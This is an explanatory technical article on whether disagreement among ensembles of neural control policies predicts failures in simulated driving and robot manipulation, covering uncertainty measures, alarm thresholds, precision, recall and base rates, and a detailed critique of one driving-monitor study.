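# Does ensemble disagreement predict real control failures? The measured evidence from driving, manipulation and locomotion

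## What is ensemble disagreement, and how does it trigger a handoff?

In robotics, a policy is the learned function that turns observations into control actions, such as camera images into a steering angle or joint positions into motor commands. Most modern policies are neural networks, which produce an output for any input, even one unlike anything in their training data. The output alone doesn't show whether the input was familiar. A common way to get that information is to train several networks for the same task, called an ensemble, run them all on the same input and measure how far apart their outputs are. This spread is the ensemble's disagreement. If it crosses a threshold, the system raises an alarm and passes control to a human or a backup controller. This transfer is called a handoff.

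The idea is older than its use in control. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) traces it to query by committee, a 1992 method for choosing which examples a person should label. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) suggests that a classifier could pass uncertain inputs to a human, for example when sorting letters in a post office. A letter can wait until someone looks at it, but a handoff in a moving car has to happen within a few seconds.

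### Training and running an ensemble

The usual method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Every member has the same architecture and trains independently on the full training set. The members differ in their random initial weights and in the order in which they see the examples. Five members is the recommended default. Bootstrapping instead trains each member on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their results worse, though Pathak and colleagues use it to keep their models diverse. In operation, the average of the members' outputs usually serves as the action, and their spread serves as the warning score.

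Five networks trained on the same data can disagree because training constrains their outputs only at the training examples. Many settings of the weights fit those examples about equally well, and the random starting weights largely determine which one a network reaches. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that different starts lead to entirely different solutions, while snapshots of one network taken during training make similar predictions even when their weights differ a good deal. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes the ensemble members as settling in different basins, which are separate low-error regions in the space of possible weights. These solutions agree near the training data, where they all have to be roughly right, but can disagree further away from it.

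Disagreement should therefore shrink wherever new data arrives. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this by rewarding a simulated robot for seeking out situations where its models disagree, because the robot has the most to learn there. A handoff monitor uses the same signal to get away from such situations.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then showed it letters. Its uncertainty rose, as it should, but the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Disagreement therefore depends on how closely an input resembles the training data, and it can be low even when the input doesn't belong to the task. In a control example, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained ten networks to balance a simulated pendulum, which has only two state variables,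 so that they could map the variance across states. The states with low variance clustered around those for which an expert had supplied the correct action. Such a map can't be drawn for camera images, which have thousands of dimensions.

### The variance of an action

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the standard measure of disagreement is the variance. With n members whose outputs are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ:

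mean: ā = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

variance: s² = [(a₁ − ā)² + (a₂ − ā)² + … + (aₙ − ā)²] / n

Take five members that each propose a steering angle in degrees, once on a familiar stretch of road and once on a strange one.

| | Steering outputs | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Spread out | −8, −2, 2, 6, 12 | 2.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 |

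On the strange road the distances from the mean are −10, −4, 0, 4 and 10. Their squares add up to 232, and dividing by five gives a variance of 46.4. The car receives the same two-degree command both times, but the variance differs by a factor of more than 2,000, which a log of the actions alone would not show.

Some papers, including one by Sekar and colleagues, divide by n − 1 instead of n, which makes every score a quarter larger when the ensemble has five members. The same alarms still occur as long as the threshold is computed with the same formula. For an action with several components, such as the joint commands of a robot arm, one can add up their variances.

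Ensemble members can also be compared on quantities other than actions. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) has each member rate a whole planned trajectory by the likelihood that an expert would have driven it, then takes the variance of the log-likelihoods. Pathak and colleagues and Sekar and colleagues compare predictions of what the robot will observe next. In reinforcement learning, where a network estimates the long-run value of each possible action, the spread of those estimates can also measure disagreement. The arithmetic is the same in every case, but the units differ, so a threshold set for one quantity cannot be used for another.

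### Lack of knowledge and noise in the world

Disagreement is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from missing data or knowledge. For example, a driving policy trained without any snow has epistemic uncertainty about driving in it. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish this from aleatoric uncertainty, the noise inherent in the observations, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. A driver who brakes at slightly different times for the same light adds this noise to the data.

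A network can learn to output a noise estimate along with its prediction. The total variance is then approximately a sum:

total variance ≈ variance of the members' predictions + average of the members' noise estimates

Suppose that each of the five networks in the table also outputs a noise variance of 4. The total variance is then 4.02 on the familiar road and 50.4 on the strange one. On the familiar road, almost all of this is noise, so an alarm based on the total could go off in noisy places that the policy handles well. The noise estimate alone does not identify inputs from outside the training data, as Kendall and Gal point out. To isolate the epistemic part, one can estimate the total and the noise and take the difference, as the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

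When data is plentiful, plain disagreement can be used without subtracting the noise. Pathak and colleagues explain that networks minimising squared error on noisy data all converge on the average outcome, so the variance between their predictions falls even though each single outcome stays unpredictable. With little data, noise still adds to disagreement, because each network fits some of it differently. Networks that converge on an average can also agree on a mistake when the average of two good actions is a bad one. Menda and colleagues assume that the expert has essentially one preferred action in each state.

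### Monte Carlo dropout, the usual rival

An ensemble of five needs five times the training and memory of one network. Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of outputs from a single network. During training, dropout randomly switches off units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, pass the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and treat the variance of the outputs, plus a constant, as the model's uncertainty. They show that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all plausible settings of the weights. The method works on any network that already uses dropout.

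Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembles gave fewer confident wrong answers than dropout networks on images from classes absent from training. *Deep Ensembles* suggests that this is because the popular approximations to Bayesian inference explore the area around one solution, while random starts reach several. Dropout can also be slower to run. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) timed both on a small steering network. Five ensemble members took 2.5 milliseconds per image, and 32 dropout passes took 13.6. The researchers also had to insert extra dropout layers, and with dropout rates above 0.40 the simulated car could no longer complete a lap.

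Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer tried both dropout and ensembles for handoffs. In *DropoutDAgger* (2017), they used dropout to decide when a learner may act and when the expert must. A year later they moved to ensembles, after a test in which several methods had to learn a wavy curve from eight points. The plain ensemble's uncertainty came close to that of a Gaussian process, a statistical model used as a reference for such problems, and the ensemble needed far less training than dropout did. However, the eight points contained no noise. On noisy data, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results from the plain variance of the predictions than from an ensemble whose members also estimate the noise.

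### From a score to a handoff

The monitor of Grewal and colleagues shows the whole loop. It watches a steering network that keeps a simulated car in its lane.

1. **Score.** For every camera frame all members predict a steering angle, and the variance of the predictions becomes the frame's score.
2. **Window.** Scores jump about from frame to frame, so the monitor condenses them over short windows. Grewal and colleagues keep the highest score in each window. Earlier work had also tried the average, with less promising results.
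3. **Threshold.** Before any of this, the car drives under normal conditions, here in sunshine. A Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, is fitted to the window scores, and the threshold goes where only a chosen small share of normal windows should exceed it.
4. **Transfer.** A window above the threshold raises the alarm. The system then disengages and asks a human to take over, or it starts a fail-safe manoeuvre.

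The share in the third step is the false alarm rate one is willing to accept, and a small share can still mean frequent false alarms. With one-second windows, a threshold that 99% of normal windows stay below produces a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. At 99.9%, there is one about every 17 minutes, and at 99.999%, the strictest setting that Grewal and colleagues tried, one about every 28 hours. They set the threshold on a single sunny run for each of their three test sets. No such run lasts 28 hours, so the strictest thresholds depend on the far tail of the fitted curve, where there are no observed scores to check it.

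Setting a threshold this way requires no recorded failures. Filos and colleagues use a validation set to choose a threshold that misses no more than a set share of dangerous cases. This directly limits the more serious error, but it requires collecting dangerous cases first. Their system also trains on the human driver's response to an alarm, which should make the same alarm rarer in future.

Menda and colleagues let the learner act only if the variance of its ensemble's actions is below one threshold and the distance between the ensemble's average action and the expert's is below another. *CubeDAgger* (2025) uses the same rule as its baseline, with the standard deviation in place of the variance. The comparison with the expert is possible because an expert supplies actions throughout training. A deployed robot usually has no such reference, so the handoff has to depend on the variance alone.

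### Four assumptions between disagreement and failure

None of the quantities above measures danger. For a high variance to predict a crash, and for the alarm to be of any use, four things have to hold:

1. Disagreement tracks unfamiliarity.
2. Unfamiliarity leads to wrong actions.
3. Wrong actions lead to failure.
4. The alarm comes early enough for someone to act on it.

If each of the four links in the chain held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, only about two-thirds of alarms would be both correct and timely (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

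The letter "I" is a case where disagreement does not track unfamiliarity. An unfamiliar scene also need not lead to a wrong action. A new billboard beside a familiar road may make the members diverge, but their average may still steer correctly. Whether a wrong action does harm depends on the surroundings, since a steering error of two degrees matters far more beside a wall than on a wide, empty road. In these cases the monitor either raises a false alarm or misses a failure, and how often each happens in a test also depends on how common failures are in that test.

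Menda and colleagues argue that states the training data does not cover are more likely to lie close to failure, because experts keep away from dangerous states. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails in tasks with bottlenecks, where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal. Such states are both familiar and dangerous, so low variance there does not show how much margin for error there is. Their larger experiment does not settle the matter, because it compared the scores of a simulated running robot and, as they note, had no strict notion of safety.

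Timing is the assumption that depends most on the machine. Grewal and colleagues look for alarms up to three seconds before the car leaves the road, because in earlier simulator studies three seconds was enough to avoid failures at 30 miles per hour. A car at that speed travels about 40 metres in three seconds. Filos and colleagues measure their signal four seconds before a crash. Both intervals must be long enough for everything that follows the alarm, including the time a person who was not steering needs to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel.

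## How is the predictive value of an alarm measured?

Whether disagreement predicts failure is a matter of counting. Researchers split the recorded runs into units, such as one-second windows, and sort each unit by whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether a failure followed. Suppose a test set has 1,000 windows, half of which lead to a failure:

| | Failure followed | No failure followed |
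|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 470 (true positives) | 25 (false positives) |
| No alarm | 30 (false negatives) | 475 (true negatives) |

Three scores come straight from this table:

recall = 470 / (470 + 30) = 94%, the share of failures that an alarm preceded

false alarm rate = 25 / (25 + 475) = 5%, the share of safe windows with an alarm

precision = 470 / (470 + 25) = 95%, the share of alarms that a failure followed

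Precision is the chance that the policy was really about to fail when an alarm sounded, which is what someone who has just heard an alarm wants to know. It depends on the proportion of failures in the test set because it is calculated from alarms in both failed and successful cases. Recall is calculated only from the failed cases and the false alarm rate only from the successful ones, so neither depends on that proportion.

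The F3 score, which Grewal and colleagues use for their simulated car, merges precision P and recall R into one number:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

Recall carries nine times the weight of precision, on the reasoning that a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. A monitor with 100% recall and 50% precision scores 91%, while one with 50% recall and 100% precision scores 53%. However, an alarm that never switches off has 100% recall and a precision equal to the failure share, so it would also score 91% on the test set above.

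Youden's index guards against this. It is recall minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.89 here. An alarm that is always on or goes off at random scores zero, because it is just as likely to sound in a safe window as in a failing one. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports balanced accuracy for robot arms. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Doubling it and subtracting one gives Youden's index, so 76% corresponds to 0.52.

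All of these scores depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises recall and the false alarm rate together, and the ROC curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing run has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC in this sense to compare monitors for robot arms, but only across runs of the same task, so that a monitor gains nothing by recognising the harder tasks. A handoff system, however, runs at one threshold, usually one with few false alarms, while part of the area comes from thresholds with too many false alarms for anyone to use.

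### The failure share

Researchers often make failures common in tests, because otherwise they would have to wait a long time for each one. In the surgical robot trials that Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe, the policy on its own failed 52.5% of the time. A deployed robot should fail far less often, and precision then drops even if the monitor works exactly as well as before. With failure share s, recall R and false alarm rate F:

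precision = sR / (sR + (1 − s)F)

For a recall of 94% this gives:

| Share of windows that end in failure | Precision at a 5% false alarm rate | Precision at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 48% |

In the bottom row, 100 of every 100,000 windows end in failure, and the monitor catches 94 of them. At a 5% false alarm rate, it also raises 4,995 false alarms, so about 53 of every 54 alarms are false. At 0.1%, it raises about 100 false alarms, roughly one for each correct alarm. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of windows that end in failure.

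Youden's index (recall minus the false alarm rate) can be the same for two monitors with very different precision. A monitor with 94% recall and a 5% false alarm rate has an index of 0.89, and so does one with 89.1% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate. When one window in a thousand ends in failure, the first monitor's precision is 1.8% and the second's is 47%.

People tend to overlook the failure share when a detector seems accurate, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of it in systems that look for damage in structures, and Stefan Axelsson warned of it in computer intrusion alarms in 2000. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions as low as one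 in a thousand.

How much precision is enough depends on what a false alarm costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked this out for simulated robot arms under vision-language-action policies, which are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In their model each alarm makes the robot stop, reset and try again. Stopping a failing run early saves time, and an unnecessary reset wastes it. The two balance at this false alarm rate:

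break-even rate = s / (1 − s) × (recall × cost saved per detected failure) / (extra cost of a false alarm)

Between 11% and 14% of the runs failed. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in at most 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. For one of the policies, a real monitor, which measured how long the arm had hardly moved, needed a false alarm rate below 1.01% to be worth using, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms therefore did more harm than ignoring them. However, all the failures in this study were timeouts, which only wasted time. Where a failure means a collision, a much higher false alarm rate can be worth accepting.

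### What would have happened without the handoff?

The top row of the table cannot be filled in when a person actually takes over after an alarm. Thompson and colleagues define a correct alarm as one where the robot "would have failed if it had operated autonomously", and the handoff prevents anyone from seeing whether it would have. Missed failures still show up in the logs, but neither precision nor recall can be calculated without the number of correct alarms.

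The most direct remedy is to record the alarm and let the policy carry on. This works in simulation and in laboratories where a failure does little harm, so the evidence comes from failures with minor consequences. Even in laboratories, people rarely let a failing attempt run to its end. In the experiments of *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the operator stopped failing attempts early, leaving only about two seconds of recording after each failure began. Stopping early means that an alarm that would have come a second later counts as a miss, and a robot that would have recovered counts as a failure.

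Letting the policy continue on public roads would risk a crash, so Waymo simulates what would have happened each time a trained operator took over from automated driving. The simulation starts from the car's recorded position and speed and runs the software the car had at the time. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 29 simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, with more than 99.9% of the takeovers leading to no simulated contact.

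The simulation is weakest at predicting how other road users would have reacted. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. In the recording, the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing while the car behind follows its recorded path, they collide, although a real driver would probably have braked. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of human reactions in such cases. The model gives one fixed response to each situation, while real drivers differ in how quickly they react, so it can turn a collision into a near miss or a near miss into a collision. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive".

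Simulations of a robot arm don't need to model other drivers, and researchers can restart a run from any saved moment. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this 128,340 times, usually with small random disturbances to the arm's movements. Restarts from the same moment could succeed or fail, so a policy has a probability of failing from that moment rather than a fixed outcome. They call a moment recoverable if the estimated chance of success is at least 50%. Of 66 failed runs by one policy, only 14 contained any moment from which the policy could recover by simply continuing. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted manoeuvre that released the object and backed away.

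A person can do better than a script. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) restored simulated runs around the point where the policy had begun to fail and let a person take over. The person completed the task in 88.8% of attempts. Both studies leave out the damage, delays and messier contact between objects that a real robot would face.

Experts can assess an alarm without a crash or a simulator. They watch the recording up to the handoff and judge where the policy was heading, but they have to imagine what would have happened next, and knowing that an alarm went off may sway them. Even when a recording shows the failure, it is hard to tell when it began. Li and colleagues had their annotator mark an interval in which each failure began, usually 10 to 40 frames long, because a single frame would have suggested too much precision. The same person marked every failure, so we can't tell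 how far a second annotator would have agreed.

Some studies use a driver's takeover as the expert judgement and count every takeover as a failure. This can overcount failures. Almost none of Waymo's takeovers were needed to prevent contact. Many had nothing to do with safety, and in others the operator was being cautious, as the job requires.

### Steps, windows and whole runs

A false alarm rate depends on whether it is measured per window or per run. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of one-second windows. If the windows were independent, about 45% of safe one-minute runs would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45). Recall is also higher when measured per run, because a failing run contains many windows in which an alarm could occur. Grewal and colleagues count windows, while Xu and colleagues count a whole run as flagged if its score crosses the threshold at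 any point, so the same percentage in both studies would describe very different monitors.

The failure share also depends on the unit. If a drive of a thousand windows ends in a crash, the failure share is 0.1% counted by window and 100% counted by run. Neighbouring windows look alike, so thousands of windows from twenty runs are much weaker evidence than the same number from thousands of separate runs.

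Whole-run scores can also be misleading when failing runs last longer than successful ones. In many simulated tasks, a successful run ends when the robot finishes, while a failing run continues until time is up, so elapsed time alone can distinguish them. Jadhav and colleagues found that elapsed time flagged every failure in one set of simulated tasks, with false alarms in about 10% of successful runs. When they compared runs only up to the length of the shortest success, the AUROC for elapsed time fell to 0.5, which is chance. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues got a perfect AUROC of 1.000 from run length alone. A similar early cut-off reduced the AUROC of their movement monitor from 0.979 to 0.637. A high whole-run score therefore needs this correction before it can count as evidence of prediction.

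### Lead time

When alarms are scored by whole runs, any alarm in a failing run counts as correct, even one that comes after the robot has dropped the object. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether a policy's successive action plans are consistent and uses a vision-language model to watch the robot's progress. It detected more than 97% of failures. Xu and colleagues tested the consistency check on its own and found that it usually raised the alarm after an average successful run would have ended. An alarm that late can stop a stuck robot but can't prevent a collision.

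Very early alarms are ambiguous too. For one monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, between 29% and 38% of the alarms came before the failure began. Some of these may have been real forecasts, but a whole-run count would also treat a false alarm as correct if the run later failed for a different reason. Requiring the alarm to fall within a fixed period before the failure, as Grewal and colleagues do, removes most of the alarms that were right by chance. It also lowers recall, because fewer alarms count as correct.

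In the simulations of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, some failures had a last moment from which the policy could have recovered by continuing. Among those failures, every monitor gave more than half of its alarms after that moment. For one policy, however, an alarm at a random time also came too late in about 73% of cases, because the chance to recover often disappeared early in the run. Alarm times therefore need to be compared with random ones, just as recall needs to be compared with the false alarm rate.

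### Where the threshold comes from

Choosing the threshold that works best on the test data makes a monitor look better than it is, because some of its success comes from fitting the threshold to those particular runs. Grewal and colleagues report each method at its best threshold on the evaluation set, whereas Thompson and colleagues set theirs on 30 separate trials.

Choosing a threshold on separate data doesn't guarantee the intended false alarm rate either. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds for a 5% rate on one set of runs, then measured the rate on another. It was about 7% for the movement monitor and 26.5% for a neural network trained on the policy's internal signals.

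Engineers need many successful runs to set a threshold with a low expected false alarm rate. Suppose they have five and set the threshold at the highest score among them. A sixth successful run is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score of all six, so the expected false alarm rate is one in six, or 17%. Getting down to 10% this way takes nine runs, and 0.1% takes 999. In their real-robot tests, Jadhav and colleagues had only five runs for setting each threshold, and they compared the monitors by AUROC, which needs no threshold.

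A monitor that raises no false alarms in 100 safe runs could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). If one run in a thousand fails, a monitor with that rate would have a precision of only about 3%, even if it detected every failure.

### Changed conditions and failures

Many monitors detect changes in conditions, and some studies test how well they do this. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) reports a method that detected a changed camera angle in all of 100 trials and raised no alarm in 100 trials without a change. This is a good result for detecting distribution shift, but it does not show how often the changed angle made the robot fail. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) gives the example of a drone whose policy is insensitive to colour and lighting. An alarm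 about new lighting would correctly detect a shift but falsely predict a failure. The method in that paper therefore raises an alarm only if the robot performs worse than a bound calculated from its training environments.

A monitor that only detects distribution shift can appear to predict failures, depending on which safe runs are used to measure false alarms. Suppose a driving policy fails in 60 of 100 snowy runs and in none of 100 sunny ones, and the monitor only detects snow. It raises an alarm in every snowy run, so its recall is 100%. If researchers measure false alarms only on the sunny runs, the false alarm rate is 0% and precision is 100%. If they also include the 40 snowy runs that ended safely, the false alarm rate rises to 29% and precision falls to 60%. Within the snowy runs, Youden's index is zero because the monitor raises an alarm whether or not the policy fails.

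Grewal and colleagues measured false alarms on sunny runs only. Other studies deliberately included harmless changes in their tests. Jadhav and colleagues recoloured the walls of a simulated scene because this hardly affected the policy's success. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) evaluated how well its method separates failures from harmless unfamiliar situations.

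It can be hard to classify a run under changed conditions as a success or a failure. Xu and colleagues set alarm thresholds on ordinary runs of a real two-armed robot, then gave it a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. Most of the methods they tested got worse, and some flagged almost every run, including successful ones. But many of those successes were slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures. The false alarm rate therefore depends on how strictly one defines success.

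### Checks for a reported score

1. **Failure share.** What counted as a failure, and how common was it? Recall and the false alarm rate are enough to recalculate precision for one failure in a thousand.
2. **Counterfactual.** After an alarm, did the policy carry on, or does the outcome come from a simulation, an expert or the takeover itself?
3. **Unit.** Does the score refer to steps, windows or whole runs, and could run length alone produce it?
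4. **Lead time.** How long before the failure did the alarm have to come, and could anyone still have prevented the failure at that point?
5. **Threshold.** Did it come from separate data, and were there enough safe runs to support the claimed false alarm rate?
6. **Safe runs.** Did they include runs under the same changed conditions as the failures?

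## Does disagreement rise before simulated cars crash?

Ensemble disagreement usually rises before simulated cars crash. In the largest test, Grewal and colleagues found that an ensemble's alarm was on in the last second before nearly all of 265 failures. Three seconds before, it caught only 70 to 79% of failures in one of their three test sets. It is hard to tell what this means for a working handoff system, because the networks that disagreed were apparently not the ones driving, and the researchers give two incompatible accounts of how they counted false alarms. Smaller studies did test the driving network on its own crashes, but their results were weaker or not quantified.

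### 265 failures in the Udacity simulator

In this test, a car laps a closed track in the open-source Udacity simulator at a constant 30 miles per hour. DAVE-2, a small network designed by Nvidia, turns each image from the front camera into a steering angle. It was trained to copy a human driver, using only images from sunny conditions. A failure means the car leaves the track.

Grewal and colleagues used three sets of simulated drives. The first has 21 laps in extreme weather, such as snow at night. The second has 30 laps in milder weather, ten each in rain, fog and snow, without the first set's large changes in brightness. The third has sunny weather but faulty steering networks. These networks come from mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately introduce typical development mistakes, such as inadequate training, to see whether a test catches them.

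The ensemble members learned from more than 32,000 images of sunny driving in both directions around the track, with some extra examples of a driver recovering from a bad position. Only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake were eligible. The researchers built 30 ensembles of between 2 and 120 members from 138 of these networks. They also tried 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes.

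They compared both methods with two older monitors. SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and raises a warning when the reconstruction is poor. It does not use the steering network. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) calculates how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. The version in this comparison raises an alarm when this influence changes unusually from one frame to the next.

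The table gives precision and recall in percent, averaged over the windows one, two and three seconds before a failure. The dropout row uses the best configuration, a 5% dropout rate with 32 passes per image.

| Monitor | Extreme weather (precision / recall) | Moderate weather | Faulty models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 42 / 100 | 91 / 89 | 100 / 92 | 78 / 94 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 42 / 100 | 96 / 92 | 100 / 95 | 79 / 96 |
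| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 91 / 90 | 98 / 93 | 96 / 94 |
| Dropout | 22 / 96 | 26 / 83 | 63 / 95 | 37 / 92 |
| SelfOracle | 72 / 95 | 44 / 84 | 65 / 57 | 60 / 79 |
| ThirdEye | 19 / 94 | 12 / 75 | 43 / 95 | 24 / 88 |

Ensembles beat dropout mainly on false alarms. Both caught over 90% of the failures on average, but about 60% of dropout's alarms were false, compared with about 20% for a five-member ensemble. Running 64 or 128 dropout passes instead of 32 did not help. The ensembles' F3 scores differed significantly from those of the two older monitors, but dropout's did not differ significantly from SelfOracle's.

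Some of this success comes from selection. The table shows the three ensemble sizes with the highest AUROC, and for ensembles of up to five members the researchers had also tried various combinations of networks. They then scored each method at the threshold that suited it best. The share of normal windows expected to stay below that threshold was 99.9% for the ensembles, 99% for dropout and SelfOracle, and 95% for ThirdEye. The ensembles did well at every threshold level, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on this choice, but the absolute scores are less reliable.

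The older monitors' scores depend partly on how they are evaluated. Stocco and colleagues reported that ThirdEye anticipated up to 98% of more than 350 failures. Grewal and colleagues used drives from that work but counted 265 failures, and they measured an average recall of 88% for ThirdEye, with three of every four alarms false. They had replaced fixed windows of 15 frames with windows based on each recording's actual frame rate, because different computers had produced the recordings at different speeds. They reported that this change affected the scores of both older monitors.

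### Weak spots behind the averages

The average column gives each test set equal weight, so strong results on two sets can offset a weak one. In extreme weather, 58% of the alarms from the ensembles of five and ten were false. SelfOracle's F3 score there was 92% against their 87%, even though it only detects unusual images. Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles outperform both older monitors "under all conditions", but of the three sizes in the table, only the ensemble of 50 does. It takes 17.7 milliseconds per image, which is manageable for a network as small as DAVE-2, but few people would run 50 copies of a large network.

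In extreme weather, precision is the same with five ensemble members as with ten, then jumps to 100% with 50. If a larger ensemble simply gave a cleaner signal, ten members would probably do at least slightly better than five. A few windows with scores close to the threshold could produce this jump. The published table gives percentages without counts, so the number of false alarms behind the 42% is unknown.

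Grewal and colleagues report nine results for each ensemble size, from three test sets and three windows. Precision reached 100%, meaning no false alarms, in five of the nine for ensembles of five and ten members, and in seven of the nine for ensembles of 50. The other results included false alarms, although the researchers write in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few models.

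Recall also depends on how far ahead one looks:

| Recall of ensembles (%) | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather, 5 / 10 / 50 members | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Moderate weather, 5 / 10 / 50 members | 100 / 100 / 100 | 97 / 98 / 100 | 70 / 79 / 70 |
| Faulty models, 5 / 10 / 50 members | 100 / 100 / 100 | 96 / 97 / 97 | 81 / 87 / 81 |

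Each column probably covers a separate second, because recall falls with distance from the failure. A three-second window that ran up to the failure would include all the later alarms, so its recall could be lower only if the threshold were higher. On this reading, 21 to 30% of the failures in moderate weather had no alarm in the third second before the car left the track. For most of these failures, the alarm came a second later, about 27 metres from the failure. That may be too late to avoid the failure, though three seconds is supposed to be enough. Using 50 ensemble members instead of ten did not make the alarm earlier. On the faulty models, ThirdEye was the best monitor at three seconds, with 91% recall but only 41% precision.

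Recall stays constant in the first row but not in the other two, which is what one would expect from an alarm that stays on throughout a snowy night, whether or not the car is about to fail. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that SelfOracle still predicted failures fairly well six seconds ahead, but warns that this may be partly because the anomalies on its tracks grew steadily by design. The extreme-weather conditions come from the same software package. The 100% recall at three seconds is therefore weak evidence of an early warning.

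In moderate weather and with faulty models, many windows three seconds before a failure had no alarm, so the alarm was not on all the time. Within two seconds of a failure, recall rose to 100%. This is the study's best evidence that disagreement increases as a failure approaches, and not only in response to a change in weather.

### Where did the false alarms come from?

The precision scores depend on which windows could produce a false alarm, and Grewal and colleagues describe these windows in two ways. In their method, they state that they counted false alarms in normal simulations, which here means sunny laps with a sound network. In their results, they write that precision "is measured in anomalous conditions", and they use this to explain why it is lower than the threshold would suggest. Their conclusion also mentions a low or zero false alarm rate in anomalous conditions. The two accounts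 cannot both be right if they describe the same precision scores.

Sunny laps are the likelier source because the description of the method is more specific. The later study follows the evaluation in *ThirdEye* (2022), whose slides show a "nominal window" next to the window before the failure. The nominal window could come from a sunny lap or from an uneventful stretch of a snowy one, so the slides don't confirm either source.

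In moderate weather, the five-member ensemble's precision was 100% at one and two seconds before failure but 72% at three. If the sunny windows and the threshold had been fixed, precision would have stayed at 100%, because missing more failures does not create false alarms. The researchers may have cut new windows or fitted a new threshold for each time before failure. Alternatively, since they averaged the scores across conditions, they may have counted a condition with no correct alarms as 0% precision.

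If false alarms were counted on sunny laps, a precision of 100% doesn't show how often the alarm goes off in snow that the car handles safely. Counting them on the bad-weather laps would be a much stricter test, and 100% precision in moderate weather would then be remarkable.

The question matters less for the faulty models, because both the faulty and the normal drives took place in sunny weather. In this set, the ensembles of five and ten had 100% precision at all three distances. But each set had only one normal lap, so a detector with a perfect score could still raise a false alarm every few laps. Failures were also far more common than on a real road, at three or four per drive. The table gives no false alarm rate, so precision cannot be recalculated for a car that rarely fails.

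### Scores from recorded drives

The ensembles were probably not steering when the cars crashed. Grewal and colleagues took all three sets of drives from earlier work, then trained new copies of DAVE-2 for their ensembles. They computed 15.7 million uncertainty scores for 380,717 images, about 41 per image, as one would expect if they ran many configurations on the same recordings. They never say outright that they scored recorded drives, but the set-up is hard to read any other way.

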